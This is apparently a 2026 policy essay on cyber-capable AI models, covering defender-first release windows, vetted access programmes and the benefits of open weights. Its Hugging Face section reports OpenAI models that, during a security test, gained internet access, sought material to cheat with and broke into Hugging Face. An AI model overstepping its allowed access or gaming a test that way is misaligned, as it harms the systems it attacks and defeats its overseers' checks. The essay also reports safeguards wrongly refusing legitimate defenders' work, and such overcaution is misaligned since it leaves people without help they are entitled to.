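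It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from restricting access. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to the companies repairing their own code. For many flaws, giving maintainers money and staff might have helped more than giving them a model that was better at finding flaws.

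### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it finished security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments in the meantime. In Z.ai's own tests, it matched Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, at finding flaws but was much worse at turning them into attacks. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) that Z.ai published the weights on the evening of August 28.

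Baptista and Chen of Reuters quoted Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI, who believed Z.ai was the first Chinese developer to publicly cite safety as a reason to delay open weights. But Z.ai did not want a long delay. It argued that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools, and that a few providers of closed models should not control them.

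Two weeks is long enough to test and improve a model's refusals, but too short for most repairs. Anthropic found that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that figure presumably excludes flaws that maintainers never patched. If a partner had found a serious flaw on the first day of Z.ai's delay, the patch would typically have been ready on the last day, leaving no time to distribute it. The delay could therefore make the published model somewhat harder for opportunistic attackers to misuse, but it could give defenders very little head start.

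### How far behind are open models?

Defenders had more time than Z.ai's two weeks if the count starts with Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced that model on April 7, 143 days before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights on August 28. Those 143 days are only a rough measure of the gap in ability, since GLM-5.3 had still not caught up at writing attacks. Anthropic's own head start was longer because it had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since February.

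The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measured the lag more systematically. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, each testing one skill. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that it thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. In these simulations, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025.

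The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to be similar to those of Opus 4.6, so the shorter figure has some independent support. The longer figure has weaker support because AISI had only a few simulated networks, with no defenders trying to stop the attack. AISI also warned that its estimate could not be used to predict how soon open models would match the large jump Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 suggests that open models took under five months to match that jump in finding flaws, and longer in exploiting them.

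AISI calls this lag "preparation time" for defenders. A Lawfare column that July described keeping dangerous models from bad actors as "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to strengthen the security of their systems instead. Both positions imply that defenders should hurry. If attackers will have the capability within months whatever a developer does, the value of a delay depends on how much protection defenders can add before then.

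### The chance that a head start works

Commey derives a formula for this race as part of a larger model of release policy. It gives the chance that one selected defender has protection working before a sophisticated adversary finds a substitute and before the developer releases the model to the public:

P = μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

- P is the probability that the defender gets there in time.
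- μ (mu) is the rate at which the defender deploys protection, per year. The average time to deploy is 1/μ years.
- λ (lambda) is the rate at which the adversary obtains an adequate substitute, per year. The average time to do so is 1/λ years.
- τ (tau) is the length of the defender-first window in years.
- e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

The formula assumes that both rates stay constant and that neither side affects the other. The chance that the adversary still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), and the probability density of the defender finishing at time t is μe^(−μt). Integrating their product from 0 to τ gives the formula. The first factor, μ/(μ+λ), is the chance that the defender would beat the adversary if the window never closed. The factor in brackets is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the window closes.

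Suppose the defender needs two years on average (μ = 0.5), the adversary needs three months (λ = 4), and the window lasts a year (τ = 1). The first part is 0.5/4.5, or 0.111. The second is 1 − e^(−4.5), or 0.989. Their product is about 0.11, so the defender has roughly one chance in nine of finishing first within the window. Withholding the model forever would barely change this, because the adversary usually finishes first, well within the year.

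The table compares this case with faster deployment, a slower adversary and a shorter window. All four cases are illustrative, because nobody has measured either rate.

| Illustrative case | μ | λ | τ | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow defender, fast adversary | 0.5 | 4 | 1 year | 0.11 |
| Faster defender, same adversary | 2.5 | 4 | 1 year | 0.38 |
| Faster defender, slower adversary | 2.5 | 0.95 | 1 year | 0.70 |
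| The same pair, two-week window | 2.5 | 0.95 | 14 days | 0.09 |

Cutting the defender's average time from two years to about five months more than triples the chance of success, even though the developer withholds the model for the same length of time. In the last row, the defender is usually faster than the adversary but runs out of time.

AISI's lag can't simply replace λ because it measures the time between two models' release dates. A particular adversary might steal weights or buy access through an intermediary much sooner, or might need months to put a downloaded model to use. Constant rates are also unrealistic for software repair, since they imply that a team that has worked on a patch for a year is no closer to finishing than on its first day. The formula also covers only one defender. If each of 1,000 hospitals had a 70% chance of deploying in time, about 300 would be exposed,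 and an attacker could choose among them.

### Records that would show protection

To show that a delay protected people, a developer would need dates for each flaw as well as totals. It should record when the model found the flaw, when the maintainers learned of it, when they released a patch, and what share of affected machines had installed the patch by given dates. Anthropic already records most of these dates but not the share of machines patched, which matters most to the people who rely on the software. Maintainers could often estimate that share from update servers or scans of internet-connected machines.

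The developer would also have to establish when attackers could have found the same flaw. Once maintainers have fixed a flaw and published the details, researchers can test each new open-weight model on the old version of the program to see which is the first to find it. If GLM-5.3 finds a flaw that Mythos Preview found in April, and most users installed the patch in June, those users were protected before GLM-5.3's weights came out. If a model that was already public in April can also find it, restricting Mythos Preview gave users no extra time to patch that flaw. Logs of failed attacks on patched machines would show that somebody tried to exploit it.

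Comparing defenders who had access with similar ones who did not would help to separate the programme's effect from repairs that would have happened anyway. Project Glasswing's expansion allows a rough version of this comparison, because about 150 organisations joined nearly two months after the first group. Anthropic did not choose either group at random, so researchers would have to match organisations by size, type of software and how quickly they had patched flaws before April. The records should include defenders whom the developer turned away and who were then attacked, since the delay may have contributed to their losses.

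Commey recommends ending a window when milestones are met, such as tested patches and coverage of widely used open-source components, rather than on a fixed date. A developer using this approach should publish the milestones in advance and say what it will do if defenders miss them. It also needs to set a final deadline, because an adversary that obtains a substitute in the meantime could attack before the remaining patches are ready.

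## Whom does structured access serve, and whom does it exclude?

A defender-first window ends when the developer publishes the model. A developer can instead keep the model behind an interface indefinitely and decide what each user may do with it. Whether this serves the public depends on how well the developer can tell legitimate users from dangerous ones, and on whom it turns away by mistake.

### Shevlane's case for controlled interfaces

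People can copy a trained model as a file, or use it as a tool without having the file. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) bases its argument on this difference. Publishing only some information works well for medical records, but badly for technology with both good and bad uses, because users know either too little to use it at all or enough to use it for anything. For example, researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT often produced offensive text, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to generate replies. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it for any purpose.

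Structured access avoids this problem because the developer keeps the model and can allow one use while refusing another. Laboratories that make DNA to order already work this way, screening each order and keeping the machine themselves.

Shevlane divides the necessary controls into two kinds. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those limits by altering the model or building their own copy. These mostly consist of keeping the weights on the developer's servers and capping the number of queries, so that nobody can collect enough answers to train an imitation.

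The use controls work in sequence. An identity check establishes who the user is, and usage rules set out what that user may do. OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3, for instance, allowed extracting keywords from a passage, banned spam, and left social media posts for case-by-case review. Filters then block requests that appear to break the rules. The developer can revoke a user's access if monitoring catches abuse that the filters missed.

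Identity matters because a request often contains too little information for a filter to judge it. One of OpenAI's test prompts is a request for a program that gets past the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies. It could come from a thief or from a tester the Mac's owner has hired. The provider can only tell them apart by knowing who is asking and who authorised the work.

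### How vetted access works in practice

According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable, the public version, has stronger safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that the earlier Fable 5, at its launch in June, passed some high-risk requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The safeguards can have very little effect on ordinary users. On one test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered the safeguards.

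Anthropic's prices for Mythos 5.2 start at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about 2.7 times Moonshot's launch prices for Kimi K3. But customers who can pay still need approval. The table shows the main routes for security work, drawn from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's guide to Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders. A red team attacks a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

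| Route | Who may apply | Main uses | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Decision target of two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks, writing attack code | Up to 75 users; target of two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Testing systems such as power grids and bank transfer networks | Up to 25 users; no target; the US government takes part in the review |
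| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults applying alone | Defensive work with fewer refusals on some general models | Approval not automatic |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security testing with specialised models | The newest, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval |

An individual applying to Anthropic's programme needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company's own red team has to show much more, such as a recognised security certificate or a paid bug bounty scheme (rewards for people who report flaws) that has run for at least a year. Anthropic also requires members to let it retain their data to check for misuse, but exempts some organisations. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

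OpenAI began its programme in February 2026. In April it announced that it was expanding access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. By September, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), thousands of defenders were using the programme across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces.

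Approval for Daybreak Blue, the lower access level, can change less than applicants might expect. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue, because Blue removes the filters around the model but not the refusals it learned in training. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Its predecessor had completed 57.3%, so even OpenAI's most trusted users had met frequent refusals.

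Individuals can't apply for Red, and Blue leaves the standard safeguards in place on OpenAI's newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. An independent researcher therefore gets fewer refusals only on older models. Anthropic is more generous to individuals. It lets those it approves use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work, but they can't get permission to write attack code.

### The investigation at Hugging Face

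In July 2026 an automated attacker, later identified as a group of OpenAI's models, broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI said that during a security test the models had gained internet access and searched for material that would help them cheat.

Hugging Face's staff wanted an AI model to reconstruct the attack from their logs. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained large volumes of real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) concluded that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". DeepLearning.AI's article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the commercial models as Claude Opus and Fable. The staff switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, whose weights they could run on their own machines, and built a timeline of about 17,600 recorded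 events. The logs and the stolen credentials in them never left the company.

Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) noted that the switch to a Chinese model attracted even more attention than the attack. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng called it "a clear example of why open models actually make cyber defense easier". He is right about this case, because safeguards meant to protect the public hindered a victim during an emergency, and open weights offered a way around them. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many other defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models.

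But the case doesn't show that GLM-5.2 was better at the work, since the commercial models failed for lack of permission rather than ability. It also doesn't show how much longer the investigation would have taken without an open model. Hugging Face is an unusual victim, because its business includes hosting open models and it had the hardware and staff to run one. A small hospital under attack would probably have neither. And we can't infer from one successful defence how often attackers benefit from the same weights.

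Prior approval might have prevented the refusals, because Anthropic and OpenAI both had verification programmes before July. It would have had to be in place before the intrusion, since even Anthropic's current two-day target is too slow for a company with an intruder in its systems. But approval would not have kept the credentials in-house, because a hosted model has to receive the logs to analyse them. Hugging Face, quoted in SC Media, advised having a capable model vetted and ready to run on one's own infrastructure before an incident.

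### Access for outside researchers

Outside researchers can ask a hosted model thousands of questions, measure how often it errs or refuses, and fine-tune it if the provider offers that service. But they need the weights to examine or change its internal workings, to be sure they can repeat an experiment on the same version years later, or to test how easily someone could remove the safeguards.

The programmes for cyber defenders don't fill this gap. They reduce refusals for security work but don't let users look inside the model, and Anthropic's programme leaves safeguards in other fields, such as biology, unchanged. Some evaluators get special access. For example, OpenAI gave the US and British government testing bodies, CAISI and AISI, its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to examine its abilities and safeguards. Academics who want to study something else have to persuade the developer to give them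 access.

Shevlane suggested two ways to let researchers study a model's internals without giving them the weights. A researcher could send the developer an analysis program, and the developer would run it and return the results. Or the developer could give approved researchers deeper access if they promised not to share anything that would help others rebuild the model. He left open how detailed such study could safely be, for instance whether researchers could examine individual artificial neurons or only broader patterns.

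Sending in a program suits analysis that the researcher can plan in advance better than exploratory work, where an odd result usually raises a new question and each one would mean another request to the developer. Both arrangements also let the developer turn down researchers who might embarrass it.

Other proposals deal with that second problem. Shevlane thought governments could require developers to allow a minimum level of outside research. He also imagined a shared platform that would host models from many developers and have expert staff to decide who could do what. This would also help university laboratories, many of which can't afford to run a controlled service for their own models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes sorting AI systems into three tiers by capability, autonomy, field of use and demonstrated safety. Independent bodies would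 set the tiers, and auditors and red teams would have structured access to systems in the upper two. Until something like this exists, most outsiders who study how models work internally will have to use open-weight ones, and their findings may not hold for the closed models that more people use.

### Does vetting favour large, rich and American organisations?

Axios called the two companies "kingmakers" because they now help decide which defenders get the best tools. The published rules partly support this objection. Anthropic's Red Team level requires security certificates, background checks and company-managed devices, which large firms can provide more easily. Smaller testing firms have a separate route, but they need a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent client work. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page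 also said that members of Project Glasswing would move into the highest tier without a new review for current models.

The evidence of an American advantage is stronger. When the US government lifted the export controls that had taken Mythos 5 offline, Anthropic restored it first to a set of US organisations. The government also helps to review every application for Specialized Access, so a foreign applicant may have to satisfy a government that isn't accountable to it. In September, OpenAI promised Daybreak Blue to every verified US government body at half the commercial price. Organisations elsewhere do get access, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had access to Mythos Preview.

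Some of this selection is defensible. Anthropic considers the laws an applicant operates under and the risk that somebody could compel the applicant to share its access. That is reasonable because a company can't easily resist its own government, but it means a hospital can be turned down solely because of the country it is in. Starting with organisations whose failure would affect the most people also makes sense when capacity is limited.

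The companies have responded by widening their programmes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model. A customer who receives only a finished patch or a security alert can do much less harm. Anthropic therefore began running Mythos 5 inside its code-scanning product and working with security companies to build it into theirs. It also offered $35 million in credits for work on open-source software.

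OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that customers of partners such as IBM, Accenture and Cloudflare can benefit from its cyber models, but only the partners can use them directly. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders with limited resources, such as water utilities, community banks and volunteer software maintainers. It is starting in the United States and plans to extend the scheme to partner countries.

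These programmes could do a lot for small American organisations, which may need a repaired system more than a model. So far, they do less to address exclusion by nationality. They also can't replace direct access in every case, because a customer who receives only patches and alerts can't ask a new question during an attack, as Hugging Face's staff needed to. The $1 billion commitment doesn't measure how many water systems became safer. Applying for the credits guarantees neither funding nor access to a model, according to OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*.

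Shevlane accepted that structured access could concentrate power in developers' hands, but doubted that publishing models would distribute it. Open weights let each person use a model freely without giving anyone a say in how others use it. He thought the public could have that say only if governments or independent bodies set the rules. The current programmes only partly meet this condition. The US government has a role at Anthropic's top level, but OpenAI's terms for organisations let it suspend a customer "in its sole discretion" and without a refund. A right of appeal outside the company would protect users more than a larger budget for credits.

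The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that companies should offer advanced cyber abilities widely through closed models, without most of the vetting, and rely on monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. He expects serious attackers to avoid services where dedicated teams watch for them, and points out that defenders far outnumber attackers. His proposal would give access to many of the people whom vetting now excludes. However, monitoring may catch an attacker only after the model has written the attack code, and the attacker keeps that code even if the company closes the account. The proposal therefore seems safer for tasks like analysing logs than for writing working attacks.

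### Figures a provider would need to publish

Outsiders can't judge these programmes from the number of members or the size of the subsidies. They would need at least the following:

- **Wrongful refusals:** the share of legitimate requests that the safeguards block, for each type of work and level of access. Independent reviewers could check a random sample.
- **Time to obtain an exception:** the typical wait and the longest waits, with emergencies counted separately. Anthropic publishes targets, which are not the same as results.
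- **Applications and rejections:** totals by country, size and sector, with the reasons for rejection and the number of successful reapplications.
- **Use and cost:** how many approved organisations actually use the model, and what they pay after discounts.
- **Misuse:** how many approved users the provider suspended, why, and how long it took to notice them.

LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* reported that Fable 5's safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure doesn't show how often the safeguards interrupt security work, because most people don't use Fable for that. If security work made up 4% of sessions, the safeguards could interrupt every one of those sessions and the overall figure could still be below 5%.

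Rejection figures are incomplete too, because they leave out organisations that never applied. Some will have lacked the paperwork, and others will have assumed they had no chance. A provider could find them by surveying the members of a network such as the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of American public bodies and is already running a pilot with OpenAI. Similar surveys abroad would show whether these obstacles are larger there.

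## What public benefits do open weights bring?

People whom a vetted-access programme turns away can still download an open-weight model. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter of July 24, 2026, published by Microsoft, argues that open weights widen access to AI, lower prices through competition, give customers control over their data and models, and make AI more secure because more people can examine it. The letter urges American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. More than 200 companies and other organisations signed it, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

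The letter contains no figures for these benefits, so the evidence has to come from other sources. Researchers and civil-society groups add four more benefits: better science, privacy, models in neglected languages, and protection from concentrated power. In the table, a benefit is "measured" if somebody has estimated its size, even roughly. It is "plausible" if the mechanism is clear and there are examples but no estimate, and "asserted" if advocates have offered only an argument.

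| Claimed benefit | Standing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper use of models | Measured | Prices and usage in 2025 |
| Lower prices for closed models too | Plausible | Clear mechanism, no estimate |
| Wider access | Plausible | Many people build on open models, but few data on what they achieved |
| Control and privacy | Plausible | Users' accounts |
| Research | Partly measured | Counts of papers, and methods that need weights |
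| Local languages | Plausible | Interviews and examples |
| Finding flaws through outside scrutiny | Plausible | Published safety studies |
| A net advantage for defenders | Asserted | Argument on both sides |
| Less concentrated power | Measured for hosting, asserted for the whole industry | Number of competing hosts |

### Access and prices

A start-up can build a product on a published model without paying to train its own. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, support this claim mostly by analogy with open-source software, citing its use in the first version of Facebook and Linux as an alternative to Windows. The analogy is only partly convincing, because a student could run Linux on an ordinary computer but can't run Kimi K3 on one. A start-up can also avoid training a model by using a closed model's API. For most businesses, the added benefits of open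 weights are a lower price and the freedom to modify the model.

Open weights lower the price of using a model because any company with suitable chips can host a published model and sell access to it, whereas the developer of a closed model controls who may sell it. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines this competition using data from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. The number of companies hosting models rose from 27 to 90 during 2025, and more than 20 of them offered some of the same open models. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores.

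Openness may not explain all of that gap. According to *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Chinese developers probably receive some state support, and some may have saved money through distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. If so, customers of closed models have paid part of the cost of the open ones. A cleaner test would compare one model's price before and after other companies could host it. Kimi K3 would suit this test because only Moonshot offered it for the first eleven days.

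Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, tried to estimate how much money is at stake. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which later signed the July letter. The paper also used data from OpenRouter, which handles just under 1% of the market. Closed models processed 80% of the tokens there and earned more than 95% of the revenue, although they cost six times as much on average. Open models typically caught up with closed models on benchmarks within three to six months.

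Nagle and Yue calculated how much customers who used closed models would have saved by switching to open ones that were both cheaper and better on benchmarks. On OpenRouter, they would have saved $104 million to $146 million in 2025, or 57% to 80% of what customers spent there. When Nagle and Yue scaled this up to an estimated $35.1 billion market, their preferred figure for the savings was $24.8 billion, with a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion under other assumptions.

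The $24.8 billion is what customers would have saved by switching to open models, but they did not switch. To estimate the savings that open models did deliver, Nagle and Yue calculated how much more the existing users of open models would have paid for closed ones. The result was between $350 million and $1.23 billion. This is the better measure of the benefit so far, and it is at least 20 times smaller than the $24.8 billion.

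Both figures have gaps. OpenRouter makes switching easy, so customers who kept paying six times as much may have valued something that benchmarks don't measure. Nagle and Yue suggest brand trust or reluctance to use foreign models as possible reasons. The smaller figure leaves out models that people run on their own machines, customised versions, and any price cuts that open models forced on closed ones. Those price cuts could matter most to the public because they would help people who never use an open model, but neither study estimates them. Open models also handle a much larger share of OpenRouter's traffic now than they did in 2025.

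A saving for customers isn't automatically a gain for society. If a company pays OpenAI $1,000 less for the same work, it gains $1,000 and OpenAI loses about as much. On Bentham's view of the public interest, the two effects roughly cancel out. Society gains more clearly when a lower price lets somebody do useful work they otherwise wouldn't have done, or when the cheaper model also takes less computing power to run.

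The price advantage may not last either. Lambert, though a prominent supporter of open models, argues in his newsletter, Interconnects, that the best closed developers will always offer the most intelligence for a given cost, because they can design the model together with the systems that run it.

### Control and privacy

An organisation that runs its own copy of a model decides where its data go, when to change versions and how to adapt the model. The July signatories argue that this protects customers from being locked in to one supplier. *Openness in AI development* (2026), by Franco Giandana Gigena of the digital rights group Access Now, similarly presents openness as a way for people to gain agency over AI and long-term independence.

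Some users want this control. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run models themselves, and found that members valued working offline, keeping sensitive data on their own machines, and avoiding silent updates that change how a model behaves. But these members are enthusiasts who have already gone to considerable trouble to run their own models, so we can't infer from their views how many other people would benefit.

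Most businesses make little use of their freedom to switch. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and that most of the others did over 90% of their work with one. Even if few customers switch, the option to do so could discourage suppliers from raising prices.

Privacy depends on where the model runs. A clinic that uses an open model through a hosting company still sends its patients' records to that company. To keep the records on its premises, it has to buy hardware or settle for a smaller model. The price studies measured hosted use, so the customers who saved money generally did not also get the privacy benefit.

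Open weights matter most to people whose government is looking for them. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, 2026), Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, describes a dissident planning a protest with an AI assistant. If she uses a hosted model, its operator can read her questions, a government can demand them, and a spy can steal them. Closed services also usually require a credit card, which many people under authoritarian rule do not have. The foundation has given AI assistants to dozens of activists, who have built tools for organising protests more securely and for communicating when the internet is down.

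Gladstein admits that models small enough to run on a phone are too weak for the assistants that activists need. His evidence is his own experience and examples, without a comparison group. A local model also can't protect a dissident whose laptop the police have seized or infected with spyware. His claim that nobody can stop people from downloading a model is too strong, since a government can block the website. Still, for a dissident, a hosted service may be no substitute for a local model, and the benefit could be large even if there are few such users.

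### Research that needs the weights

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) sort research by what researchers are trying to establish. A closed model is enough to prove that something can be done, or to suggest a solution that people can check by other means. Studying a model's internals can require the training data and code as well as the weights.

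Between these extremes are studies that measure or compare models' behaviour. Closed models could support them in principle, but there are three problems:

- **Versions change.** In one test of whether models could recognise prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60% when OpenAI updated the models between March and June 2023. OpenAI no longer offers either of the GPT-3.5 versions tested, so nobody can repeat the work on them.
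- **The product is more than the model.** A hosted service may add hidden instructions, filters or web search, so researchers can't tell which part produced a result.
- **Information is missing.** A researcher studying medical diagnosis would want the probability the model assigned to each possible answer. Asking the model how confident it is does not reliably reveal this.

A provider could solve much of the first problem without publishing anything, by letting researchers choose an exact version and keeping it available for years. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that guarantees this. So part of the research benefit of open weights comes from how companies currently run their services, and could shrink if those services improved.

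Scientists use open models heavily. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, examined 522,248 papers that cite foundation models, which are large pretrained models that people adapt to many tasks. They used a classifier to separate papers that used a model from those that only mentioned one. Since 2019, 78% of the models that scientists adopted were open. Researchers customised the model in 40% of the cases where it was open and 18% where it was closed. This difference is the best large-scale sign that scientists needed what open weights offer, although people who plan to customise a model will tend to choose one that allows it.

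The same study supports publishing small and specialised models much more directly than publishing a model like K3. Even in 2024, nearly three-quarters of the models that scientists adopted had fewer than a billion parameters, a tiny fraction of K3's size. Most were not chatbots, since image-analysis models accounted for 62% of all use. Papers that used larger models appeared in more prominent journals and attracted more citations, so scientists might gain from such models. But better-funded teams can more easily afford large models and may produce more influential papers for other reasons.

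Open weights have also helped safety research. *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) counts more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used versions of Meta's Llama to develop attacks, defences or tools for looking inside models. Developers later applied several of the results to closed frontier models, so people who never downloaded Llama may have benefited. Based on this record, the paper argues that leading companies should publish small versions of their models, which would provide much of the research benefit without releasing the full capability.

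More recent data suggest that scientists choose open models mainly for practical reasons rather than on principle. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles and identified 157,446 that used language models for research. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that relied on a single family of models, 44.0% used an open-weight one. Alibaba's Qwen appeared in 22.0% and Llama in 8.6%, down from 12.0% in 2025. After adjusting for other factors, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of papers with authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. Non-Chinese open-weight models were slightly less common in the Chinese papers. Dunivin concludes that cost, quality, language and availability are shaping these choices, rather than a general turn towards open science.

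### Local languages and poorer countries

A company that sells a model has little commercial reason to perfect it for a language with few paying customers. If the weights are open, a university or ministry can fine-tune the model on local texts without asking permission. Tse and colleagues, in a framework from China, list such adaptation among the main benefits of open weights, along with offline use where internet connections are unreliable.

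The most relevant recent evidence is *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University study commissioned by the Asian Development Bank. A digital public good is open software, data, content or AI that meets a UN-backed standard, whose requirements include protecting privacy and contributing to the UN's development goals. The researchers interviewed 20 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, then surveyed 37.

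Interviewees from richer countries mostly valued open AI as a counterweight to private laboratories' growing control of knowledge, while those from developing countries emphasised saving public money and catching up technologically. One official said AI would be useless to Cambodians if it did not work in Khmer. Other interviewees mentioned MapBiomas, which shares AI tools for mapping biodiversity, and projects in Lesotho and Indonesia that had quickly added new languages.

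These examples make the benefit plausible but don't measure it. A better study would compare a Khmer version of an open model with the best hosted model working in Khmer, and check whether patients or pupils did better with the open one. Stinckwich and colleagues conclude that openness does not guarantee a benefit to society, which also depends on computing power, local skills and someone to maintain the system. Survey respondents from countries less prepared for AI cared more about a system being free, but a model that is free to download still costs money to run.

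A survey asked 37 experts what they considered essential to a digital public good. The more importance they gave to a system being "open-source", the less they tended to give to public benefit. This correlation describes the experts' views and does not measure whether open systems help people less. At the start of 2026, the official registry contained 241 digital public goods, but no AI system had won full recognition. The study attributes this partly to the standard's strict demands for open training data, which even a useful medical model might be unable to meet without exposing patients' records.

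### Does outside scrutiny make AI more secure?

The signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They say that when many people can test a model, they can find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, and that defenders need tools as good as those attackers use. But they concede that nobody can easily trace or reverse modified versions of published weights.

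The safety studies that used Llama give reasonable support for the first step, finding weaknesses. The second step, fixing them, is harder. A programmer can read open-source code and correct the faulty line, but nobody can read a model's weights in that way. So the programmers' saying quoted by Lambert and Xu, that given enough eyeballs "all bugs are shallow", applies less well to open weights. Open models can create single points of failure too. Tse and colleagues warn that if many products use the same few open models, a flaw in one model spreads to every product that uses it.

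Anthropic, the largest American developer that did not sign the letter, accepts most of its economic argument. Within days, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement on the company's website. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control, and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He also described open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good, and said that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open weights.

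He did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access to a capability necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely.

His example was biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon that could cause a pandemic. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. Attackers could have an advantage even if defenders had the same model, because defenders must test and manufacture a vaccine and get it to millions of people, and no model can do all of that for them.

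The letter's example was cybersecurity, so each side could be right about its own field. A software company can repair a flaw and send the fix to users within days, although Project Glasswing's experience suggests it often takes much longer. There is no equivalent way to update people's immune systems. Anyone arguing that broad access helps defenders therefore has to make the case separately for each kind of threat.

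Amodei offered no measurements for his view either. He wanted rigorous testing before release to settle the question, and said it should apply to all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Such tests can show how much a model helps someone with a dangerous task, but much less about the other half of the comparison, how quickly hospitals, software maintainers or vaccine factories would respond.

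### Who holds power when models are open?

The letter also claims that competition from open models keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". Widder, Whittaker and West had already challenged this idea in *Open (for Business)* (August 2023), arguing that people used the word "open" inconsistently in AI, often as marketing. A later version, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, accepts that the most open systems let outsiders inspect, reuse and extend them, but concludes that openness alone leaves the industry's concentration of power intact.

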